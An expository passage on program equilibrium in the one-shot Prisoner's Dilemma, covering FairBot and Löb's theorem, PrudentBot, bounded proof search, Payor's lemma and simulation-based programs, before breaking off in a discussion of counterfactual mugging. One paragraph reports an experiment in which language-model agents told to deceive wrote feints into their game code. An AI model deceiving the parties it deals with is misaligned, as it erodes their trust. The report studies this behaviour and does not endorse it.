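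Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against a DefectBot. Tennenholtz proved that, if programs may randomise, every achievable pair of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1. So in one equilibrium the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Each program defects if the other departs from this arrangement.

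### Recognising an exact copy

To compare its opponent with itself, a program needs its own text. Howard solves this by writing the text in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text starts with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. The program therefore doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard also wrote a 37-line BASIC program that recognises itself in this way.

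He imagined a tournament with five copies of such a program and five programs that always defect, where every player meets every other once. Each defector gets 1 from all nine opponents, for a total of 9. Each self-recogniser gets 2 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Howard answered the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. He replied that a program could compare only the subroutine that handles this game, and the players could differ in everything else. He also pointed out that one could write two programs, each of which recognises and cooperates with the other but not with its own copy.

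CliqueBot's weakness is that it responds to how its opponent is written. If someone adds a few spaces to one line and changes the quoted copy to match, the new program behaves identically except that it cooperates with different opponents, so the two versions defect against each other. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the designers of any two cooperating programs would then have to anticipate each other.

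A more useful program would respond to what its opponent does. It could find this out by running the opponent's code, but two programs that each ran the other would never finish. A time limit would stop them, but they would then need a rule for what to do when time ran out.

One way round this is to simulate the opponent only most of the time. For example, each program can cooperate outright with probability 0.01 and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. The chain of simulations then ends after 100 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against DefectBot, the program loses an average of 0.01 by sometimes cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents, and consider them much less brittle than Tennenholtz's.

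### What two FairBots do

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues study a version with no limit on the length of the proof, so running it would require a halting oracle. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots play each other, two outcomes seem consistent with how they are defined. Both could cooperate, each having found a proof that the other cooperates, or both could defect, each having found no such proof. The situation appears circular because each program's move depends on what it can prove about the other's.

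In fact they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who devised the proof-searching agent in the twin game, first showed this in an unpublished draft. The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so call them F and G and suppose that different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "F cooperates with G" and B the statement "G cooperates with F". The symbol □ means "Peano arithmetic proves that". Arithmetic can express □A because a proof is a finite text, which a number can encode. Peano arithmetic proves each of the following lines:

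1. □B → A. F cooperates if there is a proof of B, as its program text shows.
2. □A → B. The same is true of G.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the first two lines.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can derive each half from it.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Peano arithmetic proves line 6, so F's search finds a proof of B and G's search finds a proof of A. Both programs therefore cooperate, and each gets 2.

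The argument leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The reverse program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the same six lines shows that two of these programs defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default.

FairBots can also cooperate when they use different formal systems. One might use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other might use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both prove everything that Peano arithmetic proves, and the argument for cooperation can rely on those shared theorems alone.

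Two FairBots are in program equilibrium. If a player replaces its FairBot with a program that cooperates, it gets at most 2. If the replacement defects, the other FairBot also defects, and the player gets 1. Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check a version of the cooperation argument for programs with limited searches.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

The step from □P → P to P works only when Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. It doesn't prove this for every P, so the step doesn't let one simply assume what one wants to prove. If P is the falsehood 0 = 1, for example, then □P → P amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that in this case Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

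For the FairBots, Peano arithmetic can prove line 5 without a general guarantee that its theorems are true, because a proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. By a technique similar to the one that gives a program access to its own text, one can construct a statement S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. The rest goes as follows:

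1. Suppose S has a proof. Then the equivalent statement "if S has a proof, then P" has a proof too.
2. "S has a proof" also has a proof, because checking a proof is a routine calculation that Peano arithmetic can reproduce.
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of P. So if S has a proof, P has a proof. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
4. By assumption it also proves □P → P. It therefore proves □S → P.
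5. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so Peano arithmetic has now proved S.
6. It can check that proof, so it proves □S. From line 4 it then obtains P.

For the FairBots, S is the statement "if this statement has a proof, then both programs cooperate". The supposition in line 1 is only that S has a proof, not that the programs cooperate, and line 5 produces that proof.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Suppose the other player submits FairBot with probability q, CooperateBot with probability r, and otherwise DefectBot. Submitting FairBot has an expected payoff of 1 + q + r and submitting DefectBot has an expected payoff of 1 + 2r, so a causal agent should submit DefectBot over FairBot if r is greater than q.

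Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot shouldn't cooperate with CooperateBot, though some readers may think it right to reward a trusting opponent. Their example is somebody who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, and the payoffs can be set so that it is a CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward it. The forum post announcing the paper, also called *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that if one cares about the other party enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, the game isn't a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

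PrudentBot is designed to exploit CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. It cooperates with an opponent only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot meets the first condition but not the second, since it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

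The second condition needs the stronger system because it depends on the absence of a proof. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. Showing that FairBot finds no such proof therefore requires the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can't prove and PA+1 has as an axiom. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both conditions, it could never confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against its own copy.

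With PA+1, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second test, and this is provable in Peano arithmetic. Whether PrudentBot cooperates with either then depends only on the first test, which is the same as FairBot's. The six-line argument applies again, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. The table gives the payoffs, with the row program's first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
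|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against each of the four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in the table.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs something like a test of its opponent against a third program to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Consider a program whose move depends only on what Peano arithmetic can prove about how its opponent treats it. If Peano arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates as well, so the program can't distinguish the two and cooperates with both.

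### The updateless agent as an opponent

The proof-searching updateless agent cooperates with its exact copy in the twin game but does worse against FairBot. One version of the agent has a halting oracle and looks for proofs about the highest payoff first, then works down. It soon proves that defecting against CooperateBot yields 3, so it defects.

Suppose the agent plays FairBot and Peano arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates. Then Peano arithmetic also proves "if the agent defects, it gets 3", because it can prove the condition false. The agent looks for proofs of 3 before proofs of 2, so it would find this proof and defect, which would make the original theorem false. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it therefore can't prove that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects. The agent can then get at most 1, and gets that only if its designer programmed it to defect when the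 search finds nothing better. An agent that plays chicken, by taking any act it can prove it won't take, also fails to get FairBot to cooperate, because the rule that stops the agent from proving its own move also stops FairBot from proving it.

An agent that limits the length of its proofs can do better. It always finishes, and a record of its whole run is a proof of its move. That proof is too long for the agent's own search but not for FairBot's, which has no limit. The agent can give a short proof that if it cooperates, such a record exists and FairBot will find it. So if its limit is high enough, it can prove that cooperating yields 2. It won't find a proof that defecting yields 3, since it would then defect and get 1. Both programs cooperate.

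Two unlimited updateless agents can cooperate even if their programs are in different languages, as long as they follow the same rule. Barasz and colleagues prove that when programs choose their moves entirely by what is provable, their moves against each other depend only on their rules, not on other details of their code. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that the two agents' moves match, so the argument from the twin game still holds.

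Even a small difference between the agents' rules can prevent mutual cooperation. Suppose that at each payoff, the first agent tests cooperation before defection and the second tests defection before cooperation. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each agent would stop at its first test, so the first would cooperate and the second would defect. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that if the first agent cooperates, the second does too. The first agent therefore never finds a proof that cooperating yields 2. The second doesn't either, because if it did, it would cooperate while the first defected and get 0, contradicting the proof. If both defect when their searches fail, they get 1 each.

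FairBots don't have this problem because they follow a fixed rule about their opponent and never compare the results of their own possible moves. The person who submits a FairBot has already made that comparison.

### Why no program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot's good record in the table doesn't extend to all opponents. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. Any other program would get at least 2 from that opponent, while X would get at most 1.

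There are several obstacles to finding a best program, even if we try to avoid such spiteful opponents by considering only what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. Roughly, these are programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about how the opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it inspects its opponent's text.

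TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. More generally, whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any behavior that succeeds against one opponent can therefore lead some other program to defect.

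JustBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact text, cooperates with it and defects against everything else gets 3 from JustBot. But no modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't distinguish it from FairBot. So restricting the class of programs also hides some opportunities that a better program might take.

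Some opponents also require more logical strength than a given program has. Barasz and colleagues define a series of delayed FairBots whose cooperation is progressively harder to prove. Proving that the Kth cooperates requires assuming the consistency of a system K steps above Peano arithmetic. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with any delayed FairBot beyond some point in the series.

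Barasz and colleagues think a useful notion of a best program may still be possible despite these results. They expect most opponents either to ignore predictions about the other player, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or to respond to them sensibly, as FairBot does. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against such opponents, but they have no formal version of this claim.

### Whether this cooperation is rational

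Binmore proposed the exchange of programs but still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. In the passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that a player has to consider opponents who reason differently from itself, and that rational behaviour includes being able to exploit bad play. FairBot seems to fail this test because it cooperates once it has proved that its opponent cooperates, even though it could get 3 by defecting.

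But a program that took the 3 would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have read different code. No program can get 3 from a FairBot whose formal system proves only truths. If a player rewrites its program to defect after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, the opponent will no longer cooperate, so there will be no proof to find. PrudentBot meets Binmore's demand where possible, by defecting against CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

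Someone who shares Binmore's view can accept all of this and say that the players are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They are choosing programs, and in that larger game DefectBot doesn't dominate. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend submitting FairBot and still recommend defecting in the original game. The disagreement returns when an agent must choose its own move after its opponent has read its code.

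Before submitting FairBot, a player can prove that two FairBots cooperate, and the proof is a good reason to submit it. The opponent's program also has to be able to prove that FairBot will cooperate, or it may defect. The player would have a reason to abandon FairBot only if it could switch programs after the opponent had finished reading the one it submitted.

*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* raises a further objection, that complete transparency between players about their decision procedures is logically inconsistent. A contradiction does arise if programs must predict each other perfectly, since a program that always copies its opponent and one that always does the opposite can't both succeed. Proof-searching programs avoid it because they have an instruction for when they find no proof. If FairBot meets a program that cooperates only if it can prove that FairBot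 defects, neither finds the proof it needs, and both defect.

Barasz and colleagues don't think their result shows that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and they warn against applying it directly to people, who can read each other only slightly. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even versions with limited proof searches might take impossibly long to run.

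## The same programs with a limit on the length of proofs

The FairBots that cooperate by Löb's theorem search through proofs of every length, which no computer can do. FairBot(k) is the same program, but it searches only proofs of at most k characters.

With a tiny k, two FairBots defect against each other. No proof about a program's behaviour fits into ten characters, so FairBot(10) finds nothing and defects even against CooperateBot. A limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages of text, is enough for simple opponents. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, estimate that a fully formal proof that DefectBot defects would fit within that limit. It is less obvious that any limit is enough for two FairBots to cooperate.

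### Why most people expect defection

Critch and colleagues put the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

The usual reason is a regress. To prove that the second program cooperates, the first must prove that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. Such a proof seems endless, and so too long to fit into k characters. A repeated game might offer a smaller case to start from, but there is none here, because FairBot(k) searches for a proof about FairBot(k), not FairBot(k − 1).

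A related worry is that a proof recording FairBot(k)'s whole run would be far longer than k characters, since FairBot(k) may have to check every string of up to that length. Raising k lengthens the run much faster than it raises the limit.

Both arguments rely on the assumption that a proof has to follow the computation step by step. But the proof that two unlimited FairBots cooperate uses only each program's rule for what to do if it finds a suitable proof. The remaining question is whether such a proof fits within the length limit.

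### Löb's theorem with a limit

Critch (2016) proved that it is, and published a fuller version in 2019. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy", and let f be an increasing function that a program can compute. Suppose that for some number k₁ the proof system can establish

$$\text{for all } k>k_1:\quad \Box_{f(k)}\,p[k]\;\rightarrow\;p[k]$$

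and that f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for every k above k₂. Critch calls this the parametric bounded version of Löb's theorem.

The growth condition is needed because a proof of p[k] has to include k, which takes about log k digits to write. If f(k) were smaller than that, no proof of p[k] would fit within the limit. The displayed statement would then be vacuously true even if p[k] were false, so p[k] would not follow from it.

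The argument is the same as for the ordinary theorem, except that it also counts the characters in the proofs. It assumes that checking a proof can itself be written out as a proof whose length is proportional to that of the original. Let g(k) be a smaller budget that grows faster than log k but slower than f(k). Then let S[k] be a statement equivalent to "if S[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]".

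1. Suppose S[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. Checking that proof yields a second proof, which shows that S[k] has a proof within g(k). Its length is a fixed multiple of g(k).
3. Together the two give a proof of p[k]. For large k this fits within f(k), because f(k) outgrows any multiple of g(k).
4. By the displayed statement, p[k] is true. So if S[k] has a proof within g(k), then p[k]. But that is what S[k] states, so the system has now proved S[k] for all large k.
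5. This is a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k at once. To apply it to one particular k, it is enough to add the number, which costs some multiple of log k characters. For large k the total is below g(k).
6. So S[k] does have a proof within g(k), and by line 4, p[k] follows.

Line 5 answers the worry about length. The proof needed grows only like log k, while FairBot's limit is k itself.

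For two copies of FairBot(k), take f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The displayed statement then means that FairBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof that its copy cooperates, which is what it is programmed to do. When k is above the threshold, both copies cooperate and each get 2.

### Two programs with different limits

The result extends to programs by different authors. Critch calls a program Aₘ with limit m G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most m + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text. The limit grows with ℓ because a proof about an opponent has to refer to that text.

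Let Aₘ and Bₙ be two G-fair programs, and let p[k] be the statement "Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all m and n above k". Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 characters, and pick any m and n above k. Applying p[k] to these two numbers gives a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ, which is longer than the original proof by some multiple of log m and log n.

This proof is short enough for Aₘ to find. Since m is above k, the limit m covers the original k/2 characters and the multiple of log m. The allowance for Bₙ's text, which has to contain the number n, covers the multiple of log n, provided that G grows fast enough. Aₘ therefore cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does Bₙ. This shows that if p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 characters, then p[k] is true. Since k/2 grows faster than log k, the bounded theorem applies, and there is a threshold r such that the two programs cooperate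 whenever both limits exceed r.

If r is below a million, one designer could therefore choose a limit of a million and the other a billion, without having agreed on anything, and the programs would still cooperate. If one program's limit is too low for it to find the proof, it defects, and the other defects too because it finds no valid proof that the first cooperates.

### How large is large enough

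The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. It depends on the proof language, the amount of computation needed to check a proof, and the text of the programs. Critch and colleagues list finding the actual lengths among their open problems. Existing software works out which programs cooperate with which when searches are unlimited, and they would like a version that also reports the k each search needs. They also leave open whether a limited version of PrudentBot exists.

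A program that tries every string in turn would be impractical even at a modest threshold. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that two FairBots using the search heuristics of existing proof software could reach cooperation on an ordinary retail computer, but they had not built them. If those heuristics worked only for programs written in a familiar way, the FairBots would share some of CliqueBot's brittleness. How much the two programs could differ and still cooperate is part of the same open problem.

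### Cooperating by default

Critch and colleagues call FairBot(k) DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CUPOD(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, and CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates, because it defects only when it has a valid proof. Many readers expect CUPODs to cooperate more easily than DUPOCs.

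For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, as their unlimited versions do. This follows from the bounded theorem with "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy" in place of p[k]. For small k, neither kind of program can prove anything, so each takes its default action. The table gives the payoff to each player.

| | k = 10 | k above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Two DUPOCs** | 1 | 2 |
| **Two CUPODs** | 2 | 1 |

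Two CUPODs cooperate only if their proof limit is too low for them to prove a certain logical fact, while two DUPOCs cooperate only if theirs is high enough to prove it. Only the DUPOCs' cooperation is stable. A player who replaces CUPOD(10) with DefectBot gets 3 against the other CUPOD(10), while a player who replaces a high-limit DUPOC with a program that defects gets 1. Raising CUPOD's limit doesn't fully protect it, because an opponent's code can be so tangled that no proof within the limit shows that it defects. DUPOC would defect against the same code, which gives other designers a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

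Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. If two organisations have inspected each other's rules and staff, and each is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will, a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could make itself true, even if it is not a contract and nobody enforces it. But two organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to foresee a defection may both defect once they become transparent to each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that such organisations change their policies before becoming transparent. The analogy is loose, since no institution has source code that determines what it will do.

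The outcome of DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) is an open problem. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would give DUPOC 3 and CUPOD 0. With unlimited searches, this outcome follows from Gödel's second theorem. To cooperate, DUPOC needs a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which requires proving that some statement has no proof. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because it would amount to proving its own consistency, so DUPOC defects. For the same reason, CUPOD can't prove that DUPOC defects, so it cooperates. The argument doesn't carry over directly to limited searches, because a system can prove that no short proof exists by checking every short string, although the resulting proof is very long.

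Another program tries to prove only the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy this takes almost no search, because both halves of the conditional are the same statement. It also cooperates with DUPOC when k is large, and no defector can exploit it. A probabilistic variant looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9 that is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

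### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needs an artificial statement about its own provability. James Payor found a way to do without it, which Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023). Here □ again means provability with no limit on length. The lemma is that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true of any two statements: if x holds, it holds whatever else does.
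2. □x → □(□x → x). If x has a proof, so does anything that follows from it by line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has just been proved, so it has a proof.
6. x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

To use the lemma, let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove "if all of us can prove x, then x". If every member follows this rule, the group satisfies the lemma's assumption, so x is provable and everyone cooperates. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

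FairBot looks for a proof that the other player will cooperate, while a member of Payor's group looks for a proof that the group will cooperate if its members share the belief that it will. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* pointed out that a member that could prove that the group has no proof of x would also cooperate, because the conditional would then be true by default. If all the members use the same consistent system, Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. But a member with a stronger system than the others could find one, and would then cooperate in a group that contained a defector.

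*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* explains that the lemma also relies on fewer rules of logic than Löb's theorem. Its proof never uses the step from "S has a proof" to "there is a proof that S has a proof". Löb's theorem is known to fail in some systems where an agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The post offers a version of Payor's lemma that would still hold there, although its author has since endorsed only some of the post's core intuitions. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, describes the lemma as the better candidate for agents that reason with probabilities, and objects that cooperation by Löb's theorem can depend on exactly which proof system each player uses.

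### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

The program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise copies the move of a simulated opponent, needs no proofs. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In this program, a simulation takes the place of the previous round.

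When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another one with probability 1 − ε. The chance of at least n nested simulations is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.05, the expected number is 19, and the chance of 100 or more is about 0.6 per cent. Both players cooperate and each get 2.

A larger ε shortens the chain but rewards defectors. Suppose a player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability c. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the other program gets 2 whenever its opponent cooperates, plus 1 whenever it defects itself. Its expected payoff is

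$$2\,[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)c]+(1-c)\;=\;1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,c.$$

If ε is below one half, this rises with c and reaches its maximum of 2 when the program always cooperates. If ε is above one half, always defecting is better. (Oesterheld's own payoffs reward mutual cooperation more, and the limit there is two thirds.)

| ε | Expected nested simulations | Payoff of DefectBot against the program | Payoff of the program against DefectBot |
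|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 2.20 | 0.40 |

The calculation assumes that the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Players who rely on simulation can cooperate with players who rely on proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves this for DUPOC, setting aside the limit on DUPOC's search. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC, so one can prove from its text that it cooperates if DUPOC does. One can also prove from DUPOC's text that DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program does. Together, these prove that the simulating program cooperates if there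 is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes this requirement so that the opponent need only defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot cooperates if θ = 0.95 and defects if θ = 0.99. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of these programs.

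Whether proof search or running the opponent takes less computation depends on the opponent. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run it. Running a FairBot with a large k, however, means waiting for its whole search to finish. Critch and colleagues think proof search could be more efficient than running the opponent if the programs tried the most useful hypotheses first.

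With three players, the simulations may never end if each program runs both of the others. If each does so with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so there are about 600 simulations ten levels down. Running only one of the others, chosen at random, would limit the number of simulations, but a player who sees that program defect can't tell whether it defected first or was punishing the third player.

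Cooper and colleagues (2025) solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, with one or more numbers removed from the start. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process must stop. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Without shared random numbers, simulation still supports many cooperative outcomes, but they prove that it can't support all those that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing texts. Exactly which outcomes it can support is still unknown.

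### Programs in tournaments and language models

Programmers have tried some of this in practice, mostly with cruder methods. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) and Oesterheld discussed two tournaments. Filan had entered one that limited the length and running time of each program. Many entrants just searched the opponent's code for a phrase that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament, around 2014, contained such words and defected anyway. He also conceded that "robust" has no formal definition in this literature. Researchers agree that a stray space in a program's code shouldn't prevent cooperation, but they don't agree on how a program should treat an opponent that defects 5 per cent more often than expected.

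Large language models offer another way to read an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without the programs' names and comments. It still scored 84.2 per cent with every identifier scrambled, so it wasn't relying on names. Models were less accurate when a program made random choices.

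They then had a model, Kimi K2, write the programs. In each of ten stages, two agents saw each other's previous code, wrote new programs and had them play ten rounds. They ran the experiment ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote feints into their code but did not substantially outscore their opponents. This is weak evidence about one-shot games, because the agents met repeatedly and could reward or punish each other, as players in any repeated game can.

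*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to read the opponent's code and write a program in reply. The model revises its program based on the payoffs it earns and on tests of whether the code runs. The paper reports success in simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering game. Players in those games mostly want the same outcome, so the results don't show how well the method works when players are tempted to defect. DUPOC can't be exploited because it acts only on valid proofs. A program that acts on a language model's prediction loses that guarantee, because the prediction may be wrong.

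## A payment that depends on an unknown digit of pi

A FairBot searches for a proof about another player's move. In the digit version of counterfactual mugging, the hard-to-prove fact is purely mathematical and unrelated to either party, but the agent may still have to give up money because of it.

### The coin and the digit

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives dollar amounts for the coin version. The predictor Omega, which never lies, asks the agent for $100 on tails. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. The agent will never meet Omega again, and paying will bring it nothing.

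Before the toss, the expected payoff is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 for an agent that would pay on tails and $0 for one that would refuse. An agent that knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, so Nesov has the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He also supposes that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so that the agent can't take comfort in the thought that a copy of it in another branch received the $10,000.

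Later that year, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise.

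If physics is deterministic, the coin couldn't have landed otherwise either, given the state of the world before the toss. But an agent that hasn't seen the coin can describe a world with heads and a world with tails, and neither description contains a contradiction. With the digit, one of the two descriptions is contradictory, and the agent hasn't had time to work out which.

### How sure an agent can be and still commit

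Suppose the agent hears about the digit game early enough for a commitment to influence Omega's forecast. Let p be its credence, or degree of belief, that the digit is even. A commitment to pay is then worth

$$10{,}000\,(1-p)-100\,p\;=\;10{,}000-10{,}100\,p$$

dollars. This is above zero when p is below 100/101, or about 0.9901.

| Credence that the digit is even | Expected value of committing to pay |
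|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.99 | $1 |
| 1 | −$100 |

The threshold depends on the stakes. If Omega asks for $1,000 and offers $1,000,000, an agent that is 99 per cent sure the digit is even still gains $9,010 on average by committing. Unless the agent is completely certain, some prize is large enough to justify the commitment. At a credence of 0.999999, a prize of just over $100 million would be worth the risk of losing $100.

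An agent can therefore have good reason to refuse without having a proof. Suppose it starts with no idea about the digit and consults a calculator that gives the right parity 99.5 per cent of the time. If the calculator shows "even", p is 0.995 and committing would lose $49.50 on average. An agent that has found a proof but sometimes makes mistakes in checking proofs might be only 98 per cent sure that the digit is even. It should commit, because its expected gain is $102.

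The length of the proof matters here only because it affects p. If the shortest proof is short enough for the agent to find, the agent can become certain of the parity. Otherwise it has to rely on a credence of about one half.

### Slepnev's argument for paying

The sums above show when an agent should bind itself. They don't show what it should do once it has calculated that the digit is even. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), written in response to a bargaining problem of Wei Dai's, Slepnev argued that it should still pay. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) credits him with the idea and develops it further. The argument goes as follows:

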